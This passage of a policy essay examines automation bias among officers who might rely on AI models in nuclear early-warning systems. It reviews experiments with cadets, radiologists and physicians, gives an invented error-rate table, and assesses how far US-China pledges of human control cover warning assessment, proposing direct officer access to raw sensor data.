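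The cadets' result is encouraging, although the study could not show that military training caused it. The cadets were also more willing to switch when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the matched public. Relying on testing is sensible if it covers the situation at hand, but extensive testing of a warning model would provide little evidence about how it would perform in a real nuclear attack.

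Expertise seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. It was weak or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment with 27 radiologists in which wrong AI suggestions about mammograms reduced accuracy even among very experienced radiologists. Their share of correct readings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, while that of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

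Showing people the evidence behind a machine's answer can make them more likely to accept a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then with a language model that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. After seeing the model's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

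Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when the model's citations did not seem to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when a citation did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random, so some of those questions may have been harder. Still, a warning model that listed its reasons for reporting an attack might persuade officers most when its mistake was plausible, so it would be safer for the model to link to the raw sensor reading than to summarize it.

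The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. For a duty officer, the extra work might be telephoning another command post. The evidence on time pressure is less clear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

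*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on two remedies: making the machine's answer easy to verify and having people decide before they see it. A command post could use both by having one officer judge the direct sensor feeds before opening the model's assessment. This need not take long, since officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions in less than a minute in 1979. But the physicians had also answered before they saw the model's advice, and many still gave up correct answers. The officer may therefore need to report the first judgement separately, so that the model's assessment cannot alter it.

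None of these experiments reproduces the work of a warning officer. Participants saw wrong advice often, while an officer with a good model might not see a serious error for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Model's error rate on false alarms | Share of its errors that officers accept | False reports of attack that get through |
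|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 12,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

Making the model ten times as reliable improves the final result by a factor of only 1.6 if officers become less careful and accept half its errors. If they stop checking altogether, the result is worse than with the less reliable model.

The aircraft experiments also tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they overlooked a danger when the machine raised no alarm. An officer who had watched a model correctly dismiss thousands of harmless signals could overlook the start of a real attack if the model dismissed that too.

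### What governments have promised

Governments' promises of human control have mostly concerned the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. A country could keep such a promise and still have a model assess every warning, as long as a person gave the final order. Under launch on warning, that person might have little information beyond the model's assessment.

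President Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed their agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.

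The two phrases differ in scope, because judging an alarm to be real could count as a military decision but is probably not a major military action. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since SAC's controller was involved in June 1980 when he sounded the alarm as instructed. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

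American policy goes further on paper, because General Cotton's 2025 commitment to keep a human in the loop covers informing the president's decisions, which includes warning assessment. But the commitment does not specify what the human must be able to see or do, so an officer who passes on a model's conclusion with no way to check it would still count as being in the loop.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, comes closer to addressing the quality of human review. Kahn and colleagues quote its call to train users of military AI to understand the technology's limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Such training would help officers understand how a system fails, but it would not give them raw data, more time or permission to disagree.

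A promise that covered warning assessment could require at least one officer to receive sensor data directly, without the model processing it first. Direct access to sensor data helped expose the false attack in 1979. Other countries would struggle to verify the promise, because governments keep the details of their warning systems secret. But a government would have reason to keep the promise even if its rivals did not, since direct access would protect it from its own model's mistakes.
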